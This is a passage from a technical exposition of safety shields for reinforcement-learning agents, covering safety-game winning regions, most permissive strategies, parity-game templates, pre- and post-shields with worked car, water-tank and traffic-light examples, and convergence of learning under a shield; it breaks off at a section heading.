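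$$
Y \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(Y) \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(X_i),
$$

so $Y$ is also contained in $X_{i+1}$. The algorithm therefore never removes a state of $Y$, and $X_n = W$.

Suppose the play is in a state of $W$. Since this state is also in $\mathrm{CPre}(W)$, the agent has an action that keeps the play in $W$ however the environment replies. The agent can do this at every step, so the play never reaches an unsafe state, because $W$ contains none. If the environment moves first, the agent chooses its action after seeing that move. In both cases, the agent can choose without remembering how the play reached the current state.

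Among the states outside $W$, each unsafe state has rank 0, and the rank of every other state is the number of the round in which the algorithm removed it. The algorithm removed a state of rank $i \geq 1$ because it was not in $\mathrm{CPre}(X_{i-1})$. For each action of the agent, the environment therefore has a reply that leads outside $X_{i-1}$, to a state of rank at most $i-1$. (If the environment moves first, it has one move for which every action leads to such a state.) By choosing these moves, the environment lowers the rank at every step, so the play reaches rank 0 after at most $i$ steps. In the car game, $(5, 3)$ has rank 2, so two slips are enough to reach an unsafe state.

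The intermediate set $X_i$ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for the next $i$ steps. For this car, the algorithm removes nothing after the second round, so if the agent can guarantee safety for two steps, it can guarantee safety for ever.

Safety games are determined, meaning that from each state one of the players has a winning strategy. If the agent has no winning strategy, logic alone shows only that each of its strategies fails against some behaviour of the environment, and that behaviour might differ from one strategy to the next. The proof of determinacy provides a single environment strategy that defeats them all. *Games on Graphs* (2024), a paper with the same main title as the textbook, states the result for reachability games, in which a player tries to reach a target. The environment is playing such a game with the unsafe states as its target.

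Determinacy depends on the players moving in a fixed order. If the car and the obstacle on the two-lane road choose their lanes at the same time, neither can guarantee a win, because whether they collide depends on both choices.

Because safety games are determined, the environment can force a violation from any starting state outside $W$, and no algorithm can produce a shield with an absolute guarantee for that game. To get such a guarantee, the engineer has to change the rule, the starting state or the agent's available actions, or show that the model gives the environment moves it does not have in reality.

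### The water tank's limits

The same algorithm determines when the agent may open or close the valve of the 100-litre hot-water tank. Alshiekh and colleagues report that their shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, and from closing it until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The algorithm computes both limits, which appear in neither the safety rule nor the abstraction.

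The agent must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds, which limits the levels at which it can safely open or close the valve. An open valve can raise the level by 2 litres per second if no water flows out, or 6 litres in three seconds. The rule automaton treats any level above 99 litres as a violation, so the agent must not open the valve when the level is above $99 - 6 = 93$ litres. With the valve closed, the level can fall by 1 litre per second. A level below 1 litre is also a violation, so the agent must not close the valve when the level is below $1 + 3 = 4$ litres.

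The algorithm finds these limits one second at a time. Each game state pairs a valve state, such as O1 (open for one second), with a one-litre band of water. The permitted bands are 1 to 98.

| Valve state | Further seconds the setting must last | Winning bands | Dangerous bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 2 | 1 to 94 | 95 to 98 |
| O2 | 1 | 1 to 96 | 97 and 98 |
| O3 | 0 | 1 to 98 | none |
| C1 | 2 | 3 to 98 | 1 and 2 |
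| C2 | 1 | 2 to 98 | 1 |
| C3 | 0 | 1 to 98 | none |

The first round removes the six states in which the valve has to keep its setting and the level can leave the permitted range within one second. The second round removes three more (O1 in bands 95 and 96, and C1 in band 2), and the third removes none. Of the 588 combinations of a valve state and a permitted band, 579 are therefore winning, which agrees with the remark by Alshiekh and colleagues that all but a few states are winning.

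In all nine dangerous states the valve is locked in the wrong position, so the agent has to avoid these states when it switches the valve. Opening the valve in band $k$ can lead to O1 in band $k+2$, which is winning only up to band 94. The agent may therefore open it only up to band 92, which ends at 93 litres. Closing the valve can lead to C1 in band $k-1$, which is winning only from band 3, so the agent may close it only in band 4 or above.

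Alshiekh and colleagues draw the part of the game in which the agent closes the valve when the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres. The tank might not run dry, but the shield must still forbid the action because, in the model, a litre could flow out in each of the next three seconds.

Part of the caution comes from the rule automaton, whose three water-level labels make it slightly stricter than the formula. With exact measurements, the agent could open the valve at any level below 94 and close it at any level above 3, so the coarser labels tighten each limit by one litre.

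### Following each edge once

The algorithm as described re-examines every state in each round, even though most states have no move to a state that it has just removed. A standard improvement keeps a count of the remaining options at each of the agent's states and updates it only when one of those options is removed. Colcombet and colleagues describe this improvement for games in which each state belongs to one player.

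Putting the car game in this form requires an extra state for each combination of a distance and a newly chosen speed. In these states, the environment decides whether the car slips. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Set the counter of each of the agent's states to the number of moves available there. Mark the unsafe states and put them in a queue.
2. Take a state from the queue and look at every move that leads into it from an unmarked state.
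3. If the move starts in a state of the environment, mark that state and add it to the queue, because the environment can now force a violation from there.
4. If the move starts in a state of the agent, lower that state's counter by 1. When the counter reaches 0, the agent has no safe move left, so mark the state and add it to the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty. The unmarked states form the winning region.

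Each state enters the queue at most once, so the algorithm follows each edge backwards at most once. It needs no counters for the environment's states, because one edge into the marked set is enough to make such a state dangerous.

At $(4, 3)$ the agent can keep speed 3 or brake to 2, so the state's counter starts at 2. If the agent keeps speed 3, a slip carries the car over the edge, so the counter falls to 1 when the algorithm processes the unsafe states. Once the algorithm marks $(2, 2)$ or $(1, 2)$, it also marks the environment's state reached by braking, and the counter at $(4, 3)$ falls to 0. The counter at $(6, 3)$ also starts at 2 and falls to 1, since keeping speed 3 is dangerous there too. It never reaches 0, because braking leads only to $(4, 2)$ or $(3, 2)$, which the algorithm never marks.

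Bertrand and colleagues give the same procedure from the perspective of the player who wants to reach the target. Their version increments its counters instead of decrementing them and processes the marked states round by round, which also gives each state's rank.

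## Safe strategies and the most permissive one

A strategy for staying safe can simply list, for each state in the winning region $W$, all the actions that are certain to keep the play in $W$. If the agent moves first, the list for a state $g$ in $W$ is

$$
\sigma(g) = \{\, a \in A : \delta_G(g, l, a) \in W \ \text{for every } l \in L \,\}.
$$

If the environment moves first, the agent has already seen the move $l$, so the list may depend on it:

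$$
\sigma(g, l) = \{\, a \in A : \delta_G(g, l, a) \in W \,\}.
$$

Neither list is ever empty, because $W \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(W)$.

In the car game, a state is winning if the car is at least 1, 1, 3 or 6 units from the cliff edge at speed 0, 1, 2 or 3 respectively. The agent may therefore choose a new speed only if the car would still be at least the distance required for that speed from the edge after its longest possible move, including a slip.

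| New speed | Longest move | Room needed afterwards | Allowed from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

At distance 6 and speed 2, the agent may brake to speed 1 or hold speed 2. The strategy blocks accelerating to speed 3, because that would leave the car 3 units from the edge, or 2 after a slip. At distance 6 and speed 3, holding the speed would have the same result, so the agent may only brake. Across the 33 winning states, the strategy allows 61 of the agent's 84 choices of new speed.

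### Any choice from the list is safe

If a play starts in $W$ and the agent always picks an action from the list, every later state is in $W$ too, so the play is safe forever.

This proof holds however the agent picks. The agent may maximise reward, choose at random or follow an untrained neural network, and it may change its method at every step. The list depends only on the current game state and any move the environment has just shown.

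In the car game, picking one allowed speed from the list for each winning state gives $2^{16} \cdot 3^6$, or about 48 million, memoryless strategies, all of them safe. The agent can also switch between them during a play.

### No safe strategy allows more

Suppose a winning strategy $\tau$ sometimes allows an action that is not on the list. When a play from $W$ first reaches such an action, all earlier actions were on the list, so the play is still in $W$. The environment then has a reply that takes the play outside $W$, because the action is not on the list. From there it can force an unsafe state in finitely many steps, whatever $\tau$ recommends. A play that follows $\tau$ can therefore break the safety rule, which contradicts the assumption that $\tau$ is winning.

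Every winning strategy thus uses only actions from the list, and the list is itself a winning strategy, so it is the most permissive one. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) states this as a basic fact about safety games. Alshiekh and colleagues use this property to argue that their shield interferes minimally. The shield blocks an action only if the environment, as modeled, could then force a violation.

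Permissiveness has practical uses besides leaving room for learning. Bernet and colleagues point out that a controller with more options can switch to another action when a fault makes one temporarily unavailable. An engineer who adds requirements later also has more behaviours to choose from.

### Why this works only for safety

A car that never moves is safe, so the strategy cannot guarantee that the car ever gets anywhere.

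Suppose the car also has to reach a charging post, which serves any car 5 or 6 units from the edge. A car parked at distance 10 can still get there by driving at speed 1, which moves it 1 or 2 units at a time, so it cannot skip the post's range. Its state is therefore in the winning region for the combined goal of reaching the post and never going over the edge. But the car can stay parked there forever, remaining in that region without ever reaching the post.

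A better list of actions would not solve this problem. Waiting any finite number of steps and then driving to the post is a winning strategy. A strategy that contained all of these would have to allow another step of waiting at every point, so it would also allow waiting forever.

Bernet and colleagues turn this argument into a general proof. If a losing infinite play stays inside the winning region, the agent can follow it for any finite number of steps and then switch to a winning strategy. Any strategy that contains all these winning strategies also contains the losing play. A game therefore has a most permissive winning strategy only if staying in the winning region is enough to win, which makes it essentially a safety game. A limit on the probability of harm causes a similar difficulty, because two risks may each be within the limit but exceed it together.

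### Permissive strategies in parity games

Parity games can express a much wider range of goals. Every state has a number called its priority. In the version used by Bernet and colleagues, the agent wins an infinite play if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For the charging post, the engineer could give every state before arrival priority 1 and make arrival a final state with priority 2. If the car never arrives, only priority 1 occurs, so the agent loses.

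A parity game may have no most permissive strategy. One example from Bernet and colleagues has two states, 1 and 2. From state 1 the agent must go to state 2, where it can either stay or go back. It wins if it eventually stops returning to state 1. The only memoryless winning strategy always stays in state 2, but the agent can also win by allowing itself at most one return, or at most five. Every such limit gives a winning strategy, but a higher limit permits more, so none is the most permissive. Bernet and colleagues therefore look for a strategy that contains every behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy, and they prove that one always exists and needs only finite memory.

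Their construction turns such limits into a safety game. For each odd number $p$, it adds a counter with a maximum of $n_p$, the number of states that carry $p$. A visit to a state numbered $p$ raises that counter by one, and a visit to a state with a smaller number resets it. If the counter is already full, the count carries over to the counter for the next smaller odd number. The play becomes unsafe if a count must carry over but no smaller odd number has a counter.

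The most permissive strategy in this safety game is the desired strategy, with the counters as its memory. It includes all memoryless winning strategies because a play that follows one can never visit the same odd-numbered state twice without visiting a smaller-numbered state in between. Otherwise, the environment could repeat the loop forever and win.

The counter turns the requirement that the car eventually reach the charging post into a deadline. The car can make at most as many moves before arriving as there are states in which it has not yet arrived.

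The safety game can be exponentially larger than the original, but the algorithm does not have to build it. For each state, it stores only the highest counter value from which the agent can still win. If the original game has $n$ states and $d$ different numbers, the algorithm takes $O(n^{d/2+1})$ time and $O(nd \log n)$ space. These matched the bounds known in 2002 for finding the winning region alone.

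### Keeping the goal within reach

A shield can protect progress in a weaker sense by keeping the goal achievable. The engineer first computes the winning region of the full goal, then treats every state outside it as unsafe. At distance 7, speed 2 poses no risk from the cliff, but a slip would carry the car past the charging post to distance 4, and the car cannot reverse. The new shield therefore blocks speed 2 there but lets the agent approach at speed 1.

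*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) builds shields of this kind for agents that cannot observe the full state. The shield tracks the set of states the agent might be in. It allows an action only if, from every set that could result, the agent can still reach the goal with probability 1 without entering a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that such a shield prevents dead ends but cannot force the agent to reach the goal.

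The 2020 paper also proves that every *fair* policy that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability 1. A policy that always gives every allowed action some chance is fair, and the paper concludes that most reinforcement-learning policies are fair. That is plausible during exploration, when agents try different actions. A finished policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value need not be fair. Even a fair policy may take a very long time to reach the goal.

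*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) keeps recurring goals achievable in the same way. Its specifications are written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic, and require certain behaviour from the agent as long as the environment meets stated assumptions. Both the assumptions and the required behaviour can include conditions that must hold again and again. In one example, a mine pump must run after high water but stay off after methane appears, and any high water must eventually clear. The agent could not guarantee that the water would clear if methane never went away, so the engineers had to add the assumption that methane is repeatedly absent for two consecutive steps.

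The experiment with this pump also gives a measure of the benefit of permissiveness. High water and methane could occur together in the test environment, which the original rules had excluded, so Georgescu and colleagues used repaired rules that gave methane priority. A fixed controller, which followed one winning strategy for the repaired rules, obeyed them in every run with an average reward of about −1,018. A learning agent could choose among many winning strategies behind their shield, which repaired its own rules during operation. This agent also obeyed the repaired rules in every run and averaged about −765. An agent without a shield scored −672 but failed in every run. The shield does not enforce that water always clears eventually, and these scores do not show whether it would.

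### Strategy templates

To enforce progress without prescribing a single route, a strategy has to state what the agent must not postpone forever. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, do this with a *strategy template*, which places three kinds of condition on the agent's moves:

- The agent must never take an *unsafe edge*.
- It may take a *co-live edge* only finitely many times.
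- If it visits the starting states of a *live group* of edges infinitely often, it must also take some edge of that group infinitely often.

For a safety game, the unsafe edges are the agent's moves out of $W$, and the template is the most permissive strategy. For a game with a goal, the algorithm finds the states from which the agent can make a move that leads to the goal whatever the environment does, and puts those moves in a live group. It then adds these states to the goal and repeats. For the charging post, the first group includes driving at speed 1 from distance 7, and the next includes driving at speed 1 from distance 8. The car may wait at either distance for any finite time.

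A template for such a goal still misses some winning strategies. In an example by Anand and colleagues, the agent can move to its goal directly or first pass through a state from which the environment might send it there. A strategy that tries the indirect route first and moves directly only when that fails is winning. But if the environment always sends the agent to the goal from that state, the agent never takes the direct edge, so the strategy violates the template.

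Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as solving the game with the corresponding standard algorithm. Engineers can combine templates for several goals by imposing all their conditions at once. These conditions can conflict, for example when one template requires the agent to keep taking an edge that another lets it take only finitely often. The algorithm then searches for strategies that eventually avoid the state where the conflict occurs, and it may miss an existing solution.

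Anand and colleagues found no such failures in tests on more than 1,400 parity games, which they made by adding random goals to games from a synthesis competition. When they added the goals one at a time, their program was faster than an established solver in 97% of cases, averaging 91 milliseconds against 208. It ran out of time on two games but never returned too small a winning region. Random goals may conflict less often than the requirements of a real machine, so these tests are only moderate evidence of what happens in practice.

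If both players move at the same time, the agent may need to randomise. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must enter a region alone while a second robot tries to enter with it. The second robot can counter any fixed choice of direction. The template therefore requires the first robot to give both directions a positive probability in certain states, so that it enters the region alone with probability 1.

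### Shields that enforce progress

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, use templates to build a shield that pushes an agent towards its goal. The shield takes the probabilities $\mu(a)$ that a trained policy gives to the available actions and adjusts them:

$$
\mu''(a) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\
\mu(a) - \gamma\, c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\
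\mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to a live group } H.
\end{cases}
$$

Here $c_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken the co-live action, and $c_H$ is the number of times it has visited the live group's starting states since it last took one of the group's actions. Other actions keep their value. The shield rescales the results to sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold $\theta$, and rescales again. The engineer can change $\gamma$ while the agent runs, for instance to send a robot to its charger more urgently when the battery is low.

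Suppose a car is parked at distance 7 and its policy gives waiting a probability of 0.9 and driving at speed 1 a probability of 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the two are equally likely after eight steps of waiting, because the weight of driving has risen to $0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9$. With $\theta = 0.05$, the shield rules out waiting after 170 steps, so the car is certain to leave even if every random choice until then was to wait.

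A shield with a small $\gamma$ interferes little. Anand and colleagues prove that if every state is winning, a suitable choice of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ keeps the discounted reward as close to the original policy's as desired. They prove the same for average reward over an infinite run when the agent must visit its goals again and again, but only if it can also get from every state to every other. A car that cannot reverse does not meet this last condition.

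Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 random grid worlds in which a robot collected rewards and had to keep returning to certain cells. Each test lasted 100,000 steps. For a similar average reward, the robot visited the required cells far more often with the shield than when they only made its policy more random. Raising $\gamma$ increased the visits further but reduced the reward, especially where the required cells were far from the rewarding ones. They could not obtain the tools for the two most similar shielding methods, so the tests do not establish that this shield is better than others.

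## Turning the winning region into a shield

A shield enforces the list of safe actions while the agent runs. It stores the game's transition function $\delta_G$, the current game state $g$, and either the winning region $W$ or a table of the allowed actions in each winning state. At every step, it reads the sensor readings and the agent's action, restricts or replaces that action if necessary, and updates $g$ to the next game state.

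For the car near the cliff, four minimum distances can replace the table. The agent may choose a new speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 only if the car is at least 1, 3, 6 or 10 units from the edge, respectively.

Some shields do not need to store $g$. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this is possible if the rule concerns only the present moment and the latest sensor report determines the state of the abstraction. The car's shield meets these conditions because it needs only the current distance and speed. The water tank's shield has to store $g$ because a reading of the water level does not show how long the valve has been open.

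### The pre-shield

A pre-shield acts before the agent decides and gives it the list of actions that the most permissive strategy allows. Alshiekh and colleagues use the version in which the environment moves first, so the shield already has a label $l$ from the sensors when it produces this list. It then outputs $\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g, l) = \sigma(g, l)$, the set of actions $a$ with $\delta_G(g, l, a) \in W$.

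The agent picks an action $a$ from this list, and the shield then updates its stored state to $\delta_G(g, l, a)$. The shield needs the label $l$ before it can produce the list, and it needs the agent's choice $a$ before it can update its state.

If the agent moves first, as in the car game, the shield has to wait for the next sensor report before it can update.

Suppose the car's agent always picks the highest speed on the list, and the car slips in the second and third steps.

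| Step | Distance, speed | Speeds within reach | Speeds on the list | Agent's choice | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | (9, 1) | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | (6, 2) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | (3, 2) | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | no |

The car stops 2 units from the edge and stays there, because speed 1 requires a distance of at least 3.

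A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of permitted or forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that can. TempestPy, the Python library presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, passes the list to these versions as a mask with one true-or-false entry per action.

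A pre-shield can also restrict a person's choices. In a 2017 journal article, Bloem and colleagues apply one to a human operator who plans drone missions. They argue that such a shield must also explain its restrictions simply, which is unnecessary for a learning algorithm.

### The post-shield

A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and then checks the choice. In the definition by Alshiekh and colleagues, its output is a single action:

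$$
\lambda_{\text{post}}(g, l, a) =
\begin{cases}
a & \text{if } \delta_G(g, l, a) \in W,\\
a' & \text{otherwise},
\end{cases}
$$

where $a'$ is a fixed action with $\delta_G(g, l, a') \in W$. The choice of $a'$ may depend on the state and the label. If the agent moves first, both conditions must again hold for every label.

The shield updates its state with the action it sends to the environment, not the one the agent proposed. Suppose the agent proposes closing the water tank's valve and the shield keeps it open. If the shield updated its state with the proposed action, it would record that the valve had been closed for one second and base later decisions on that error.

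For the car, let $a'$ be the hardest braking, which is on the list in every winning state. This time the agent proposes to accelerate at every step, and the car slips in the same steps as before.

| Step | Distance, speed | Proposed speed | Executed speed | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | (9, 1) | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | (6, 2) | 3 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | (4, 1) | 2 | 0 | no |
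| 5 | (4, 0) | 1 | 1 | no |

The shield overrides the agent in steps 3 and 4. In step 5 it lets the car move again, because speed 1 is safe at distance 4.

A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and engineers can attach it to a policy that has already been trained without one. But when the shield replaces an action during training, the agent receives a reward for an action it did not propose, so the designer has to decide how the agent should learn from that reward.

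### Why the shield works

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action and that the real run never breaks the safety rule. They give the proof for pre-shields and note that the proof for post-shields is similar.

The proof requires the initial state $g_0$ to be in $W$, a condition the paper leaves implicit. At every state in $W$, the most permissive strategy allows at least one action, and every action it allows keeps the play in $W$, so the shield never runs out of actions.

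This shows only that the play in the game stays in $W$. The game state $(q, q_M)$, made up of the rule state and the model state, links the game to the real environment. The shield updates both parts with the labels and actions of the real run, so $q$ is always the state that the safety automaton would reach on that run.

All states in $W$ belong to the safe set $F_G$, where $q$ can be an error state only if $q_M$ is one too. A run can therefore break the rule only if the abstraction has rejected it. A correct abstraction accepts every run the real environment can produce, so none of these runs breaks the rule.

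### Why it blocks no more than it must

The proof of minimal interference constructs an environment in which a blocked action would be dangerous. Suppose the shield blocks an action after some run. Alshiekh and colleagues turn the abstraction itself into an MDP, whose states are pairs $(q_M, l)$ of a model state and a label. After action $a$, the next state is equally likely to be any pair in the set

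$$
\{\, (q_M', l') : q_M' = \delta_M(q_M, (l,a)) \in F_M,\ \ \exists a':\ \delta_M(q_M', (l',a')) \in F_M \,\}.
$$

Every finite label sequence that the abstraction allows then has positive probability, provided the agent takes the matching actions. This MDP fits the abstraction and could have produced everything the shield has observed so far.

The shield blocked the action because taking it would let the environment force a violation in finitely many steps with moves that the model allows. In the constructed MDP, each of the necessary moves has a positive probability, so a violation is possible whatever the agent does later. A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail in at least one environment that fits the model.

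In the car example, the constructed MDP is a road on which the car, when moving, slips with probability 1/2 at every step. At distance 5 from the edge and speed 1, the shield blocks acceleration to speed 2. If the car accelerated and slipped, it would be at distance 2. Even if it then braked as hard as possible, to speed 1, a second slip would carry it over the edge, so the probability of a crash would be 1/4.

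The real road may be much safer than this. If slips are independent and happen once in a thousand steps, the same manoeuvre ends in a crash once in a million attempts. If the road never freezes, the manoeuvre is harmless. The shield blocks it in all these cases because it has to work on every road that fits the model. A blocked action is therefore not necessarily dangerous in the environment where the agent operates.

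The engineer can make the shield less strict by proving more about the environment. If the engineer proved that the car never slips and removed slips from the model, the new shield would allow speed 2 from distance 4 instead of 6.

Minimal interference also does not determine how often a post-shield overrules the agent during a whole run. The frequency depends partly on the replacement actions, because each one affects which states the agent reaches next.

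### Choosing the replacement action

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* leaves the replacement rule to the user. The simplest rule always picks the same action, such as braking or doing nothing, but the engineer has to check that this action is safe wherever the shield may need it. Doing nothing would be a bad choice for the car, because if it holds its speed at distance 6 and speed 3, it can no longer stop in time.

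The shield could instead choose the safe action closest to the agent's proposal. With this rule, the car that always proposes to accelerate would go through the same states as the car with the pre-shield. The shield would overrule the agent in steps 3, 4 and 5 instead of only in steps 3 and 4, although both rules block the same actions in each state. Hard braking changes the agent's plan more at first, but it leaves the agent freer in its next choices.

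The shield can also pick the action with the lowest risk. This works if the model contains probabilities, but in a pure safety game every action on the list has zero risk. The designer then needs another measure. *Towards Responsible AI* considers post-shields that maximise a fitness function, for example one for robustness. For the car, such a function could measure how much room remains beyond the minimum safe distance after the worst outcome. At distance 6 and speed 2, braking to speed 1 leaves 3 spare units even after a slip, while holding speed 2 leaves none.

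These rules do not depend on the agent's goal. If the agent estimates the future reward of each action, the shield can pick the safe action with the highest estimate. Alshiekh and colleagues propose a more general version in which the agent submits a ranking $(a^1, \dots, a^k)$ of one or more actions. The shield executes the first safe action in the ranking and chooses a safe action itself only if no ranked action is safe.

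If the agent ranks every available action, the ranking must contain a safe one while the play is in $W$. The post-shield then has the same effect as a pre-shield whose agent picks its highest-ranked safe action. A shorter ranking gives the agent less influence over which action is taken, but the agent does not have to evaluate every action.

### From raw observations to game states

A program has to translate each observation, such as a camera image or an exact position, into a label or a state of the abstraction before the shield can look it up in its table. In TempestPy, the user writes this translation as a Python function that returns a value for each variable in the model. If the model uses the same coordinates as the environment, the function only copies them. If the environment is continuous, the function has to assign each measurement to one of the model's cells.

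Alshiekh and colleagues used a very coarse translation for a simulated car that had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step in a 480-by-480-pixel area and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The agent received the car's coordinates and the sine and cosine of its heading. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was less than 60 pixels from a wall. A right-angle turn takes this car 12 steps, in which it travels 36 pixels, so the warning comes early enough for it to turn away from a wall ahead.

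The translation must use the same boundaries as the abstraction. In the tank example, the agent may close the valve in band 4 or above, which starts at 4 litres. If a programmer numbered the bands from 1 instead of 0, a level of 3.5 litres would be in band 4. The shield would then let the agent close the valve, and the level could fall to 0.5 litres, below the permitted minimum, before the agent was allowed to open it again.

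This kind of mistake lies outside the game, so a correct solver cannot detect it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* avoids it for a collection of grid worlds by generating the model automatically from the environment's definition, so no separate translation is needed. No such definition exists for a camera on a real road. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

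### What to do outside the winning region

The correctness proof does not cover a shield that starts outside $W$. If a driver switches on the car's shield at distance 5 and speed 3, which is outside $W$, the list of safe actions is empty, because any safe state with an action on its list belongs to $W$.

If the system's normal starting state is outside $W$, the engineer learns this before the system runs. The engineer can then use the environment's winning strategy, such as two slips in a row from distance 5 and speed 3, to find what is wrong with the model or the rule. If the model is right and no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues recommend relaxing the safety requirements where possible.

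A system can also end up outside $W$ during operation, for instance because the environment behaves differently from the model. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the designer prepare a fallback, which may be a predefined action such as braking or landing, or the safest action available.

TempestPy uses the second kind of fallback. If no action meets the user's risk limit, its pre-shield allows only the actions with the lowest risk. Suppose the probability of a slip in the model is 10%. At distance 5 and speed 3, a car that brakes as hard as it can goes over the edge only if it slips twice, which has a probability of 1%. If it holds its speed for one more step, it is certain to go over, so the fallback makes it brake.

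Without probabilities, this rule would allow either braking or holding speed, because both have a risk of 1 against an opponent that always finds the worst move. A designer who uses a pure safety game should therefore specify a fallback such as hard braking, which at least saves the car if the road turns out to be dry.

### Shields for finished designs

The 2015 shield by Bloem and colleagues is a post-shield for a finished circuit rather than a learning agent. It intervenes only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable for some future inputs. The engineer does not have to model the circuit, so the same shield works for any design with the same inputs, outputs and critical rules.

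In this setting, a badly chosen correction can force the shield to make further ones, because the circuit receives no information about the correction and continues as if its own output had gone through. A learning agent does not have this problem, since after a shield replaces its action, it observes the resulting state and chooses its next action from there.

Bloem and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with the traffic-light controller, using only the rules that both roads can't be green at once and that green can't pass from one road to the other without a red phase. In step 2, the controller mistakenly turns both lights green. This table compares two possible shields.

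| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | both red | both green | first road green | first road green | both red |
| Shield A | both red | second road green | both red | first road green | both red |
| Shield B | both red | both red | first road green | first road green | both red |

Shield A gives green to the second road, so it has to insert a red phase in step 3 before it can follow the controller again. Shield B shows red on both roads and can follow the controller again in step 3. Both obey the rules, but shield B deviates for one step instead of two.

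The shield cannot use the controller's future outputs, so it has to choose a correction that works well for every output that could have been correct. Bloem and colleagues' shield therefore tracks several possible states at once. If the controller shows green on both roads while the farm road has green, the correct output could have been to keep the farm road green or to turn both lights red. The shield continues from both possibilities and rules one out when a later output fits only the other. It counts a second mistake only if an output fits none of the remaining possibilities, a policy the paper calls "innocent until proved guilty".

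They call a shield *k-stabilizing* if it deviates for at most $k$ consecutive steps after a mistake, including the step of the mistake. To build one, they add a counter for the remaining recovery steps to a safety game and treat any deviation outside the recovery period as unsafe. Their program tries $k = 1$ first and increases $k$ until the shield has a winning strategy or $k$ reaches a limit set by the user. For their traffic light, $k = 1$ was enough, and the shield needed only 5 memory elements and 41 logic gates.

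This construction assumes that mistakes are rare. If the circuit makes another mistake before the recovery period ends, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer has to stay close to the circuit's output. The paper also describes a variant that restarts the recovery period after each mistake, though a suitable shield is then less likely to exist.

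For many safety-critical systems, no value of $k$ works, because the circuit could always continue in a way that prolongs the deviation. The 2017 article introduces *admissible* shields for these cases. When such a shield can guarantee a recovery, it recovers in as few steps as possible. When it cannot, it chooses a correction that allows the fastest recovery if the circuit later behaves favourably.

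Shields for learning agents have no such limit on how long they may intervene. If the car is parked 2 units from the edge and its agent keeps proposing to accelerate, the post-shield will overrule the agent at every step for as long as the agent runs.

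## What a shield does to learning

An agent behind a shield still learns by trial and error, but the shield removes some of its actions or changes their effect. This could stop the agent from settling on a policy, lower its final reward, or change how long learning takes. Proofs cover the first two effects fairly well. The effect on learning speed depends on the task, and the evidence for it comes mostly from small simulated worlds.

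### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that their estimates converge on any finite MDP, provided the agent keeps trying every action. Q-learning is the best-known example. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate towards the reward $r$ it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

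$$
Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big],
$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the move.

Alshiekh and colleagues extend such proofs to shielded agents by treating the environment and the shield together as a single MDP. Its states are pairs $(s, g)$ of an environment state and the game state stored in the shield. Suppose the agent proposes $a$ and a post-shield executes $e = \lambda_{\text{post}}(g, f(s), a)$, where $f(s)$ is the label of $s$. The new transition probabilities are

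$$
\mathcal{P}'\big((s,g),a,(s',g')\big) =
\begin{cases}
\mathcal{P}(s,e,s') & \text{if } g' = \delta_G(g, f(s), e),\\
0 & \text{otherwise},
\end{cases}
$$

and the reward is the one for executing $e$ in $s$. With a pre-shield, $e$ is always equal to $a$, but each state offers only the actions on the shield's list. Either way, what happens next depends only on the current pair and the agent's action, so the combination is an MDP, and any algorithm that converges on all MDPs converges on this one.

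The argument fails if the shield or its replacement rule changes during training. A post-shield may pick its replacement at random, but the probabilities must stay fixed for each state and proposed action. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that start strict and relax as the agent improves. The argument applies to such a shield only once it stops changing.

The learner also has to see the shield's state, unless what it observes already determines that state. If the water tank's agent sees only the water level and the valve's position, its proposal to close the valve sometimes works and sometimes doesn't in what looks like the same state. Giving the agent the shield's count of seconds solves the problem. The car's agent near the cliff already observes enough to determine the shield's state, so it faces an ordinary MDP with the same states as before.

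Most agents in the experiments below use neural networks, which lack general convergence proofs even without a shield. For these agents, the argument shows only that the shield leaves the learning problem in its usual form.

### How much reward the shield can cost

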